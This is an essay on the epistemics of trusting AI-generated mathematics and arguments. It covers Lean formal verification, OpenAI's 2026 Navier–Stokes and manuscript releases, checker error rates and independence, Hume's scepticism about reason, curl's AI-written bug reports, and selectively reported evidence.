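Many ordinary proofs also fail to be transferable, because they contain mistakes. D'Alessandro, in *Transferable and Fixable Proofs*, calls a proof broken if it has an error that makes the argument fail and that a typical expert couldn't repair at a glance. He calls it fixable if experts could repair it without significant new mathematics. A reader who carefully considers each step of a broken proof shouldn't be convinced, since one of the steps is wrong. Even so, mathematicians accept many proofs that are broken but fixable.

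His examples include Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which is about the shape of certain three-dimensional spaces. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott worked through Perelman's papers in detail and found incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, all of which they could correct using Perelman's methods. Perelman got the credit for the theorem. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups has many known errors and presumably some unknown ones, but group theorists still call the result a theorem.

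D'Alessandro concludes that transferability combines two requirements. The first is that a competent reader could in principle check every step, and he agrees that an acceptable proof must meet it. The second is that the proof as written contains everything an expert needs to recognise it as correct. He would replace the second with a weaker requirement he calls corrigibility, which is that the proof must be correct in outline and the mathematical community must be able to repair whatever is wrong with it.

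This is a good description of how referees behave. In a survey of journal editors, about half expected referees to work closely through part of a paper's reasoning but didn't insist that they cover all of it. Line Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians and found that referees usually compare each intermediate result with what they already know, and go line by line only through the parts that surprise them. Andersen concluded that published proofs often contain minor errors but rarely ones that can't be fixed.

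With an AI system of unknown reliability, corrigibility lets some trust back in. A reader who accepts a proof because its mistakes are probably fixable is relying on experience of how mistakes usually turn out, and that experience comes from human authors. Someone who skims the routine steps of a human proof assumes that a competent mathematician rarely gets those wrong. A new system might get them wrong quite often while handling the difficult parts well. (How often a careful human reviewer misses an error is a separate problem.)

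### Certificates

A certificate is information that comes with an answer and makes it easy to check, however hard the answer was to find. The factors 83 and 97 are a certificate that 8,051 is composite. A failed Miller–Rabin trial is also a certificate that a number is composite. For example, if the number picked to test 91 is 2, then dividing 2⁴⁵ by 91 leaves a remainder of 57, which could not happen if 91 were prime. This holds whether or not the 2 was chosen at random, so when the test finds that a number is composite, others can check the result without trusting whoever ran it.

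Often only one of the possible answers to a question has a certificate. Take the question of whether a network has a route that visits every point exactly once. A reader can check a proposed route by tracing it, but if someone claims that no route exists, there may be no short certificate to check. Fallis discussed a laboratory method that represents the network's connections as strands of DNA, mixes them, and looks for strands that encode a complete route. If none turn up, there is very probably no such route. But as Easwaran notes, a reader of the published result has only the author's word that the experiment happened, as with the drug trial a chatbot might cite.

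Primes can have certificates too, though less obvious ones. A number *n* is prime if there is some number *a* for which *a*^(*n*−1) leaves a remainder of 1 on division by *n*, while *a*^((*n*−1)/*q*) does not, for any prime *q* that divides *n* − 1. For 97, *a* = 5 works. The primes that divide 96 are 2 and 3, so there are three powers to check: 5⁹⁶ leaves a remainder of 1, 5⁴⁸ leaves 96, and 5³² leaves 35. Someone who doubts a chatbot's claim that a number is prime does better to ask for this certificate than for a list of random trials. A reader must know the theorem behind the certificate to use it, but can look it up in a textbook rather than trust the chatbot.

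### How a proof assistant works

Most theorems have no certificate that a person could check in a minute. Formalising a theorem means writing its statement and proof in a language such as Lean, so that a program can verify every step.

Authors rarely write out every step of a proof. They give Lean instructions such as "simplify this expression" or "use induction here", and Lean expands them into a complete proof from basic rules. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. The software that expands the instructions is large and may have bugs, and an AI system that writes the instructions may be very unreliable. Neither matters much, because the kernel rejects a bad proof wherever it came from, and a proof it accepts after 999 failed attempts is as good as any other.

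A Lean proof that contains the word "sorry" is incomplete, because users type it in place of a step they haven't proved yet. Lean will still process the file, with a warning. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results that it said solved long-standing open problems or made substantial progress on them. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI published a 249-page manuscript together with Lean proofs of all ten results, none of which contained "sorry".

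A reader with a complete Lean proof doesn't need to trust the system that wrote it, but must still trust the kernel and the computer it runs on. This trust is modest because the kernel is small, many people have examined it, and independent checkers can process the same proof.

The axioms and definitions are more likely to cause trouble, as *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) illustrates. A textbook might refer to "the least number *n* for which *x* + *y* = *n* has no solution in natural numbers". There is no such number, because *x* = *n*, *y* = 0 is always a solution. But the standard Lean function for the least member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. If an AI system uses this function to translate the textbook, *n* becomes 0 without an error, and Lean will accept a proof about a number that the textbook did not define.

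The reader must also trust that the formal statement matches the claim in words. If someone asks for a proof that there are infinitely many odd numbers, and the AI system instead formalises and proves that there are infinitely many primes, the kernel will accept the proof. Bastounis and colleagues describe a large-scale failure of this kind. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Lean users soon looked at the output. For one book, Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, but Jack McCarthy reported that he couldn't find a single one without a fatal error. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful.

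Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always determine whether a text like the one about the least number *n* refers to something that exists. This would be true even if the program could solve the halting problem, which is to predict whether any given program will ever stop. The theorem rules out an automatic translator that always produces a translation and is always faithful, but it doesn't prevent a mathematician from reading one formal statement and its definitions and confirming that they mean what they should.

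Checking that the formal statement matches the intended theorem is often quick, even when the proof is huge. Bastounis and colleagues mention that Anthropic's recent formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem took 13 million lines of Lean, and they worry that mistranslations in such long proofs will be very hard to catch. But the theorem involves only whole numbers, addition and powers, and its formal statement fits on a line or two. A reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can check that statement, run the kernel and ignore the rest. The length matters to someone who wants to use the intermediate results, because each has its own statement and definitions to check.

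### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is whether that flow can become infinitely fast at some point. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. OpenAI published a paper in English and a Lean proof.

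Bastounis and colleagues compared the Lean proof with the paper and found that they don't match, so the proof doesn't confirm the paper. In one lemma, the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function by using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest result in the Lean code needs *m* + 5 and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the paper bounds a quantity that involves the fluid's pressure, and the Lean code proves a different bound by a different method. To find the mismatches, the team asked OpenAI's own GPT-6 Astra about certain passages and told it that they were already worried about them. Those were leading questions, but the team followed up with careful manual checks, and any reader can confirm the difference between *m* + 4 and *m* + 5 by comparing the two documents.

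This can happen because an AI system producing a formal proof starts from the paper's argument and revises its Lean version until the kernel accepts it. If a step in the paper is wrong, the system may replace it with a correct one along the way. For example, Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to formalise a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. The model returned a Lean proof based on the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), so the kernel verified the theorem even though the written proof was wrong.

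Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper contains a mistake. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem is well supported. But the paper's own argument needs the same scrutiny as any other unverified proof, and a mathematician who wants to use its pressure bound should check that bound rather than rely on the Lean code.

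OpenAI's theorem also may not answer the question people had in mind. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, explains that the model made the equations blow up by applying a contrived external force to the fluid. The official statement of the problem allows this, as option C, but most experts were interested in fluids without such a force. Three mathematicians have since posted a proof that OpenAI's method can never work without a contrived force. "The Clay Problem is settled", the mathematician Luis Silvestre told Howlett, but he thinks the main problem is not settled. No proof assistant could have detected this, because a formal statement can match the official one exactly and still not be what most specialists wanted to know.

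A proof can be verified without teaching anyone anything. The paper is 166 pages long, and in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians who believed the proof was technically correct said they had learned very little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". This may not matter to someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true, but mathematicians usually hope that the solution to a famous problem will contain ideas they can use on other problems, and the kernel's check doesn't show whether it does.

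### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model in a public repository, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. OpenAI consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about the release, but the panel did not endorse the findings.

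The evidence for these results varies much more than it did for the ten in August. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, cites the repository's figure that about 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, for a company representative's statement that about 50% of the results came out without full verification. The two figures may count different things, but either way, around half of the results had no complete machine check.

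The overall share can also mislead someone who cares about one subject. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. A sign error had invalidated a central argument in one, and the other two relied on a construction from that manuscript. The company also revised fourteen others, repairing some proofs, correcting some claims and clarifying some assumptions. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's November article, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

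In D'Alessandro's terms, the fourteen look fixable, and the three were broken in a way that OpenAI couldn't repair overnight. Together they make up 2.4% of the manuscripts, but that counts only problems found within a day, so the true share with errors could be a lot higher. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to turn out correct or correctable, but also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly worried about the proofs without a Lean check.

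If a manuscript has a Lean proof, the reader can compare the formal statement with the stated theorem and, if they match, accept the theorem without trusting OpenAI or its model. Given the Navier–Stokes comparison, the reader shouldn't assume that the written argument is also correct. If there is no Lean proof, someone has to read the written argument. Concluding that the unformalised papers are probably fine because the formalised ones passed would be a risky inference about their source.

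The reader should also note which version they have. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI will record corrections as new versions and keep the earlier ones public. Some of the revisions changed the claims, so a theorem copied out on 6 October may no longer be the one OpenAI endorses.

The manuscripts can be hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the writing as AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted it if a stranger had emailed it to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. A proof that a specialist can't follow isn't transferable to that specialist, even if it is correct. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive about the manuscripts he looked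 at, which he thought were better at citing other people's work. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first. That would at least have given mathematicians some theorems to rely on while they struggled with the rest.

### A proof that nobody outside can read

On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results and released the model's output for two of them. One is a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to turn around in. The other is a disproof of a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be. The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern particle physics. OpenAI says the model has proved that the theory "exists", meaning it has a sound mathematical foundation. Proving this is part of another of the million-dollar problems.

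The company has not released this 1,147-page proof. Shortly after a meeting of mathematicians at the Royal Society on 29 October, the Hindustan Times reported that a committee of five physicists was deciding what to do with it. The committee said that before releasing it, they "would like to be convinced that it is correct".

Caution is understandable three weeks after the sign error, and an early release could waste many people's time. But until the proof is public, other mathematicians are like someone who has only a chatbot's word that 8,051 is not prime. They can consider OpenAI's record and incentives, but they have no steps to check. If the committee becomes convinced and says so, other mathematicians will have the testimony of five experts, which is much better evidence than a company's announcement, but they still won't be able to judge the proof on its merits until they can read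 it.

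## What a fallible check is worth

Suppose the five physicists become convinced that the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof is correct. How confident everyone else should be depends on how often a committee like this one passes a flawed proof. It also depends on how often the system that wrote the proof gets such things right, even though checking was supposed to make that irrelevant.

The source matters again because a reader knows only that an argument looked sound when they checked it, not that it is sound. Like an expert's endorsement, the reader's verdict is an imperfect sign of a good argument, so the source still provides some evidence about whether the argument is good.

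Call an argument sound if its premises are true and every step follows. Let *r* be the share of a source's arguments that are sound, *a* the probability that the checker passes a sound one, and *f* the false-acceptance rate, which is the probability that the checker passes an unsound one. Suppose that *r* = 0.5, *a* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.2. Of 1,000 arguments, 500 are sound, and 475 of those pass. The other 500 are unsound, and 100 of those pass too. So 575 arguments pass, of which 475 are sound, or about 83%. In general,

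P(sound | passed) = *ra* / (*ra* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

Iizuka's formula for filtering claims is the special case in which the reader is equally good at accepting right claims and rejecting wrong ones. Separating the two abilities is useful because one matters much more than the other. The table keeps *a* at 0.95 and varies the other two numbers.

| False-acceptance rate | 90% of the source's arguments are sound | 50% are sound | 10% are sound |
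|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = 0.6 | 93% | 61% | 15% |
| *f* = 0.2 | 98% | 83% | 35% |
| *f* = 0.001 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

A reader with *f* = 0.2 catches four out of five bad arguments. An argument from the worst of these sources that passes this reader's check is still more likely to be unsound than sound, while the reader can be 98% confident in one from the best source that passes. The bottom row is the only one where it hardly matters who wrote the argument.

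Even there, the result still depends on the source. Passing the check multiplies the odds that an argument is sound by *a*/*f*, which is 950 in the bottom row and less than 5 in the row above. A factor of 950 outweighs the differences between the three sources in the table, but it wouldn't outweigh every difference. If only one in a hundred of a source's arguments is sound, an argument that passes the check in the bottom row has a 91% chance of being sound. If only one in a thousand is, the chance is 49%. The false-acceptance rate therefore has to be low compared with the share of the source's arguments that are sound, and a reader who knows nothing about the source doesn't know how low it has to be.

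Getting better at recognising good arguments helps very little. For the worst source and *f* = 0.2, raising *a* from 0.95 to 1 moves the result from 35% to 36%, while halving *f* moves it to 51%. Readers probably know less about *f* than about the other numbers, because they may never find out that they accepted a bad argument, whereas they may well hear from the defenders of a good one they rejected. *f* also depends on the mistake as well as the reader, since some mistakes are harder to spot than others. If 70% of a system's arguments are sound but its mistakes get past the reader 60% of the time, an argument the reader accepts has a 79% chance of being sound, compared with 83% for a weaker system with more obvious mistakes.

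Checking the factorisation of 8,051 remains reliable because its false-acceptance rate is tiny, even for a reader who is careless with arithmetic. Suppose the chatbot had offered 83 × 93, and the reader gets one multiplication in a hundred wrong. The reader would accept the wrong factors only if a slip gave exactly 8,051, and most slips would give some other number. A proof assistant's kernel also has a very low false-acceptance rate, but a reader who misreads the formal statement can still accept a proof of the wrong theorem.

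Readers who have no idea what *r* is should use its average, which is all that matters for a single argument. A reader who thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be the 90% source or the 10% source should use 50%, which gives 83% when *f* = 0.2. Finding out which source it is would still be useful, because the answer would change that figure to 98% or 35%.

What a reader can conclude from a rejection also depends on the source. When a reader with *f* = 0.6 rejects an argument from the best source, there is a 53% chance that the argument was sound, because the source makes few mistakes and the reader misses many of them.

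### Long arguments and second checkers

If an argument has 200 steps, each with an independent 0.5% chance of being flawed, the probability that all 200 are right is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. Suppose a checker catches each flaw with probability 90% and never raises a false alarm. Among 1,000 such arguments, about 367 are sound, and they all pass. The other 633 or so contain at least one flaw, and the checker stops all but about 39. An argument that passes is therefore sound with probability 367/406, or about 90%.

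That is a big improvement for one reading. If a second checker is equally good and independent, about 4 of the 39 get through, and the probability rises to 367/371, or about 99%.

The value of a second checker depends on how independent its misses are from the first one's. A checker might catch 90% of flaws because it has a 90% chance of noticing any given flaw, or because all trained readers notice the same 90% and miss the rest. One checker is equally useful in both cases. But in the second case, adding more checkers with the same training doesn't help, and the probability of catching a flaw stays at 90%. Between these extremes, if a second checker catches half the flaws that the first one missed, the probability rises to about 95%.

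Miller–Rabin trials are independent because each uses a fresh random pick. Checks by mathematicians have no such guarantee, and two who learned the subject from the same textbook may both overlook the same hidden assumption. A chatbot checking its own argument is even less reliable as a second checker, since whatever caused a mistake may also cause the chatbot to miss it. Another company's model may be better, but if the two learned from much the same text, there is no reason to multiply their error rates as though they were independent.

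Checking an argument in a different way often helps more than rereading it. A tired reader could miss the wrong factorisation of *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 on both readings, but substituting *x* = 0 exposes it at once.

### Trying until something passes

The false-acceptance rate applies to one argument at a time. With *f* = 0.2, a reader who sees one unsound argument will probably reject it. If the reader sees ten such arguments, and the verdicts are independent, the probability of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

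Human authors rarely produce ten separate arguments for the same false claim, but anyone can ask a chatbot for another attempt. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true, and that half of the chatbot's arguments for it are sound if it is true and none are if it is false. After one attempt that passes the check described above, the claim is 74% likely to be true. If the reader knows only that at least one of ten attempts passed, the probability is 53%, barely above the original 50%, because at least one argument will almost always pass if the claim is true and usually will even if it is false.

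The true figure may be higher or lower than 89%. If all ten attempts make the same mistake, a reader who notices it once will notice it every time, and the probability that the reader accepts at least one falls towards 20%. If each new attempt removes whatever the reader objected to in the last, the probability could rise above 89%, because the remaining mistakes are the ones this reader doesn't see. A stricter checker delays the problem but doesn't remove it. With *f* = 0.001, the chance that at least one unsound argument passes is 1% for ten arguments and 63% for a thousand.

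### Hume on doubting one's own reasoning

David Hume saw in the eighteenth century that a checker's fallibility affects even mathematics. In *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he accepts that the rules of the demonstrative sciences are certain, but points out that people make mistakes when they apply them. He concludes that "all knowledge degenerates into probability", because anyone who has worked through a proof should also consider how often their understanding has misled them and how complicated the question is.

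His evidence is how mathematicians behave. He says none of them fully trusts a new result immediately. Their confidence grows each time they run over the proof, grows further when their friends approve of it, and is highest once the learned world agrees. Merchants don't rely entirely on their accountants' skill either, and set out their books for extra security. He also argues that short calculations are no exception. A long sum consists of single additions, so if each addition were certain, the whole sum would be too. But a long sum is only probable, and there is no exact length at which sums stop being certain.

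Nelson (2024), in *Hume's "Of scepticism with regard to reason" and the Degeneration of Knowledge*, notes that commentators disagree about whether the argument extends to intuitive knowledge. For demonstrations, this part of the argument seems right, and the formula roughly expresses it. A reader's past mistakes are evidence about *f*, which is never quite zero.

Hume then argues that a judgement such as "my reasoning is 90% reliable" is itself a piece of reasoning, so it might be mistaken too. It therefore needs a new correction, which he thinks must weaken the original belief a little more. That correction is also a fallible judgement, so it needs another, and so on without end. Hume claims that nothing will be left of the belief, however strong it was at first and however small each reduction.

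According to *Probability and Skepticism About Reason in Hume's Treatise*, most commentators think something has gone wrong here, and they usually blame Hume's account of how the probability shrinks. One arithmetical problem is that endless reductions don't have to add up to a total loss. If the first doubt removes 10% of the reader's confidence, the second removes 5% of what remains, the third 2.5%, and so on, the reader's confidence never falls below about 81% of its original level.

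A more basic problem is that doubting one's reliability needn't reduce one's confidence in the conclusion. Someone who puts their error rate at 10%, then realizes it could equally well be 5% or 15%, still has an average error rate of 10%. Being less sure of the estimate gives them no reason to be less sure of the conclusion. Further doubt can even increase confidence. If the flaw rate in the 200-step argument is exactly 0.5% per step, the argument has a 37% chance of being sound. If the rate is equally likely to be zero or 1%, the average is still 0.5%, but the chance rises to about 57%, because there is now an even chance that the argument has no flaws.

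*Probability and Skepticism About Reason in Hume's Treatise* defends Hume by denying that he had this kind of probability in mind. It argues that reasoning, for Hume, consists of linking ideas in the mind, and that treating probabilities as features of propositions distorts his project. This may well save Hume's argument as an account of human psychology, but it doesn't give a modern reader, who can do the arithmetic, a reason to worry about the regress.

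Another well-known reply is that the sceptic's argument refutes itself. If it is strong, then reason has some force, and if it is weak, it can't overthrow reason. Hume rejects this reply as too quick. He thinks the sceptical argument depends on reason for its authority, so the two would weaken together until both were gone. He adds that nobody has ever sincerely believed the sceptical conclusion, since nature makes us judge just as it makes us breathe. After one or two rounds of self-examination, the thinking becomes strained and has little power over belief. This explains why people stop, but the arithmetic is more help than the psychology in deciding whether they are right to stop.

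### Evidence that one may be reasoning badly

Philosophers now discuss Hume's starting point as higher-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2022) defines this as evidence about a believer's rational capacities, performance or evidential situation. In its main example, a pilot called Aisha correctly works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel. She then sees from her altitude that she is at serious risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning but leaves people feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time.

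Christensen (2010), in *Higher Order Evidence*, argues that evidence like this differs from ordinary evidence about the world. An updated weather forecast can make yesterday's expectation of sun obsolete without suggesting that anyone reasoned badly, but news that one is tired or drugged, or that competent people disagree, does suggest this. Christensen concludes that the most rational response to such news can involve violating some epistemic ideal. Ideally, people believe what their evidence supports, and Aisha's instruments do support the conclusion that she has enough fuel. But given the altitude, it seems she should be much less confident of it.

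The formula shows how much confidence she should lose. If pilots in her condition are as likely to reach a "yes" when the answer is no as when it is yes, then *a* equals *f*. Her calculation then gives her no evidence about the answer, and she should return to whatever confidence she had before doing it. For someone judging a chatbot's proof late at night, the evidence is usually less dramatic and the loss of confidence smaller, but that evidence also concerns *f*.

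Not everyone agrees that such evidence should always have this effect. Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order Evidence and the Limits of Defeat*, argues that giving it this effect leads to a puzzle, because correct rules of belief can then conflict. One rule would have Aisha believe what her evidence supports, while another would have her suspend judgement. Conee (2021), in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment*, sketches Lasonen-Aarnio's main argument to answer it. On that argument, if unanswered doubts about one's reasoning always defeated a belief, at however high a level, the rules for justified belief would have to be complex without limit. Nobody could follow such rules, and the rules are meant to guide people, so some of these doubts must leave the belief justified.

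Her argument resembles Hume's regress but draws the opposite conclusion. Hume argues that endless levels of doubt eventually leave no belief, whereas she argues that the doubts can't all count because the levels are endless.

She may be right about the higher levels. For the first level, though, Christensen's view seems better for anybody who has to act. Of a hundred pilots in Aisha's position, about fifty are wrong, and they feel just as clear-headed as the others. If they all trusted their own calculations at that altitude, many would run out of fuel. Aisha calculated correctly, which is an achievement, but she has no way of knowing that she is one of the fifty or so who did.

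### How sure is sure enough

A reader doesn't need certainty to act. Suppose that, compared with doing nothing, acting on a claim gains *G* if the claim is true and loses *L* if it is false. With probability *p* that it is true, acting is better on average if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means that

*p* > *L*/(*G* + *L*).

If the possible loss is no bigger than the possible gain, as when a reader picks a film on a chatbot's advice, it is enough for the advice to be more than 50% likely to be right. If the loss is nine times the gain, the advice needs to be more than 90% likely to be right, and if the loss is ninety-nine times the gain, more than 99%. A check that is good enough for choosing a film can therefore be inadequate for choosing a dose of medicine, even if the chatbot's two arguments look equally good.

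The reader needs the probability that the claim is true. This is somewhat higher than the probability that the argument is sound, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion, as the one with the wrongly factorised cubic did. Using the probability of soundness is therefore slightly cautious, provided the reader has no other evidence against the claim.

The reader can also use the rule to decide whether another check is worth the time. Suppose that acting on the 200-step argument saves ten hours if it is sound and wastes ninety if it isn't. The threshold for acting is then a 90% chance that the argument is sound. After one check the chance is just above that, and acting saves only 0.4 hours on average. If the reader first gets a second, independent check, and acts only if the argument passes again, the average saving is 8.2 hours before subtracting the time the check takes. The second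 check is therefore worthwhile if it takes less than about 7.8 hours.

### The cost of checking

The time it takes to find a sound argument depends on the source, even if the checker never makes a mistake. If one check takes *c* hours, finding one sound argument takes *c*/(*ra*) hours on average, because the checker also has to read all the others. Such a checker can ignore the source when deciding what to believe, but still needs to consider it when deciding how to spend their time.

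Daniel Stenberg, who founded and still leads curl, has described this problem in detail. Curl is a free program and software library for transferring data, with perhaps thirty billion installations. People send the project reports of vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. In *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025), he wrote that each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours each. About 20% of the year's reports were AI slop (worthless machine-written submissions), and only about 5% of all reports had turned out to describe genuine vulnerabilities. At 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report, that makes 30 to 240 person-hours for each genuine one.

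The team couldn't easily use the reporters' records to decide what to read. HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, lowers the reputation of users who send in bad ones, but they can open a new account. The Linux news site LWN reports that Stenberg also added a form on which people had to declare any use of AI. The form worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting that they had used AI. He blamed the money, because the project paid $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, so everyone claimed their flaw was critical.

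In January 2026, curl received seven bug reports within sixteen hours. ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* says that some described real bugs but none described a vulnerability. That month, Stenberg announced that the rewards would end, and they stopped on 1 February.

By April, he reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. The share of confirmed vulnerabilities had recovered to around 15 or 16%, roughly its level before AI-written reports became common. If each report still took the same time to check, finding a genuine vulnerability would have taken about a third as long as it did before this recovery.

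The team's workload got worse instead. Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and in *The pressure* (2026), published in May, Stenberg wrote that he was spending almost all his days on them. In his weekly email of 24 October 2026, he reported about ten new ones a day. Better reports also take longer to judge, from hours to days per issue according to *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), his slides for a talk that month. A typical slop report described a function that didn't exist and a crash that didn't happen, which someone who knows the code can dismiss quite quickly. When a report is technically correct, the team has to work out whether an attacker could use the flaw.

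Some people have advised the project to ignore anything made with AI. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg refuses, because a real vulnerability endangers users whoever found it. He is right, since dismissing a report because of its origin would be the genetic fallacy. His refusal also fits the decision rule. With so many installations, missing a serious flaw could do so much damage that even a report with a small chance of being right may be worth reading. He adds that AI-written reports now often come with a good reproducer, a short program that triggers the problem. This works like a certificate as long as someone runs it, since the old slop reports included made-up output. But a reproducer shows only that there is a bug, not whether it matters for security.

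According to *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), since 26 October the project has also required people to submit vulnerabilities of low or medium severity publicly, so that anyone can help assess them. Over 90% of earlier submissions were below high severity.

On 5 November, curl received a batch of 45 claimed vulnerabilities from an Anthropic scanning service it had asked to join. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team judged five to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs, and three not to be bugs at all. The remaining one had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

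The source was right that something was wrong with the code in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but right that the problem was a vulnerability in only five (11%). The project had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability, which probably lowered the second figure. A checker with *a* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.2 who passed one of these claims could be 98% sure of the bug, but only 37% sure of the vulnerability. Stenberg writes that the project may reconsider taking part if the findings remain this trivial. When he published the figures, thirteen days after the batch arrived, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed.

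## Sound reasoning from selected evidence

A reader can check every sentence of an argument correctly and still reach the wrong answer because the author left out facts that support a different one. So a reader can ignore the source completely only if the argument omits nothing relevant.

A valid proof can't mislead in this way, because new information can weaken it only by casting doubt on a premise or a step. New information can weaken other kinds of argument even if their premises are true. If a chatbot recommends a drug because a trial of 4,000 patients found fewer strokes, the trial may be real and the inference reasonable, but the recommendation fails if five larger trials found no difference. A historian may conclude from a king's letter that the king was planning a war, but a second letter may show that he was bluffing. Philosophers often put their arguments in deductive form, but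 they usually support the premises with examples they choose themselves. Someone who argues that lying is always wrong can describe ten lies that ruined lives and leave out a lie that protected a refugee.

### Eight considerations out of twenty

Suppose 20 independent considerations bear on a claim, and each either doubles or halves the odds that it is true. Eight favour the claim and 12 count against it. Starting from even odds, a reader who hears only about the eight will double the odds eight times and reach 256 to 1 in favour, while a reader who hears about all 20 will reach 16 to 1 against. The first reader believes nothing false about the eight considerations and has done the arithmetic correctly.

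The mistake was to ignore how the eight were chosen. Yudkowsky makes this point in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* with a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time, but the listener doesn't know which side. A speaker flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and each tail halves them. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If his rule was to report every head, the other seven flips were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 against. The listener should therefore consider how the speaker chose which flips to report, as well as how they landed.

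The Monty Hall problem works the same way. A contestant picks the first of three doors, one of which hides money, and the host opens the second to reveal an empty room. If the host always reveals an empty room behind a door the contestant didn't pick, switching to the third door wins two times in three. If he opens a door only when the contestant has already picked the one with the money, switching always loses.

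With the 20 considerations, the same eight facts can mean very different things.

| How the source chose what to report | Odds after hearing the eight |
|---|---|
| It picked eight considerations at random, and all were favourable | 256 to 1 for |
| It reported favourable ones only, up to a limit of eight | about 3 to 1 for |
| It reported every favourable one | 16 to 1 against |

In the middle row, the reader learns only that at least eight considerations are favourable. The chance of this is over 99% if the claim is true and 34% if it is false.

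A reader who hears the favourable considerations one by one, without knowing how many are coming, is also in the middle row until the source stops. In a comment on his essay, Yudkowsky says that the listener's confidence should rise with each point and then drop sharply at the speaker's "Therefore". Here it would be about 75% after the eighth point and 6% once it was clear there was no ninth. But if the user had asked for eight reasons, stopping at eight would not show that the source had run out, and the reader should stay at 75%. Asking a chatbot for every reason it can find is therefore more informative than asking for a set number.

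The reader also needs to know roughly how many considerations there are. If there were only ten, eight favourable ones would leave the odds at 64 to 1 for the claim, but if there were 16, the odds would be even.

### Starting from the conclusion

In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Several signs give imperfect evidence of which one. For example, boxes with diamonds are more likely to have a blue stamp. The owner of box B outbids the other owner for the services of a clever arguer. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with every sign in its favour.

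The bidding determined the bottom line, so that line is evidence only of which owner paid more, and nothing he adds above it can make it a better guide to where the diamond is. A curious inquirer would instead list the signs on both boxes and then write down a probability based on them, say 85% for box B.

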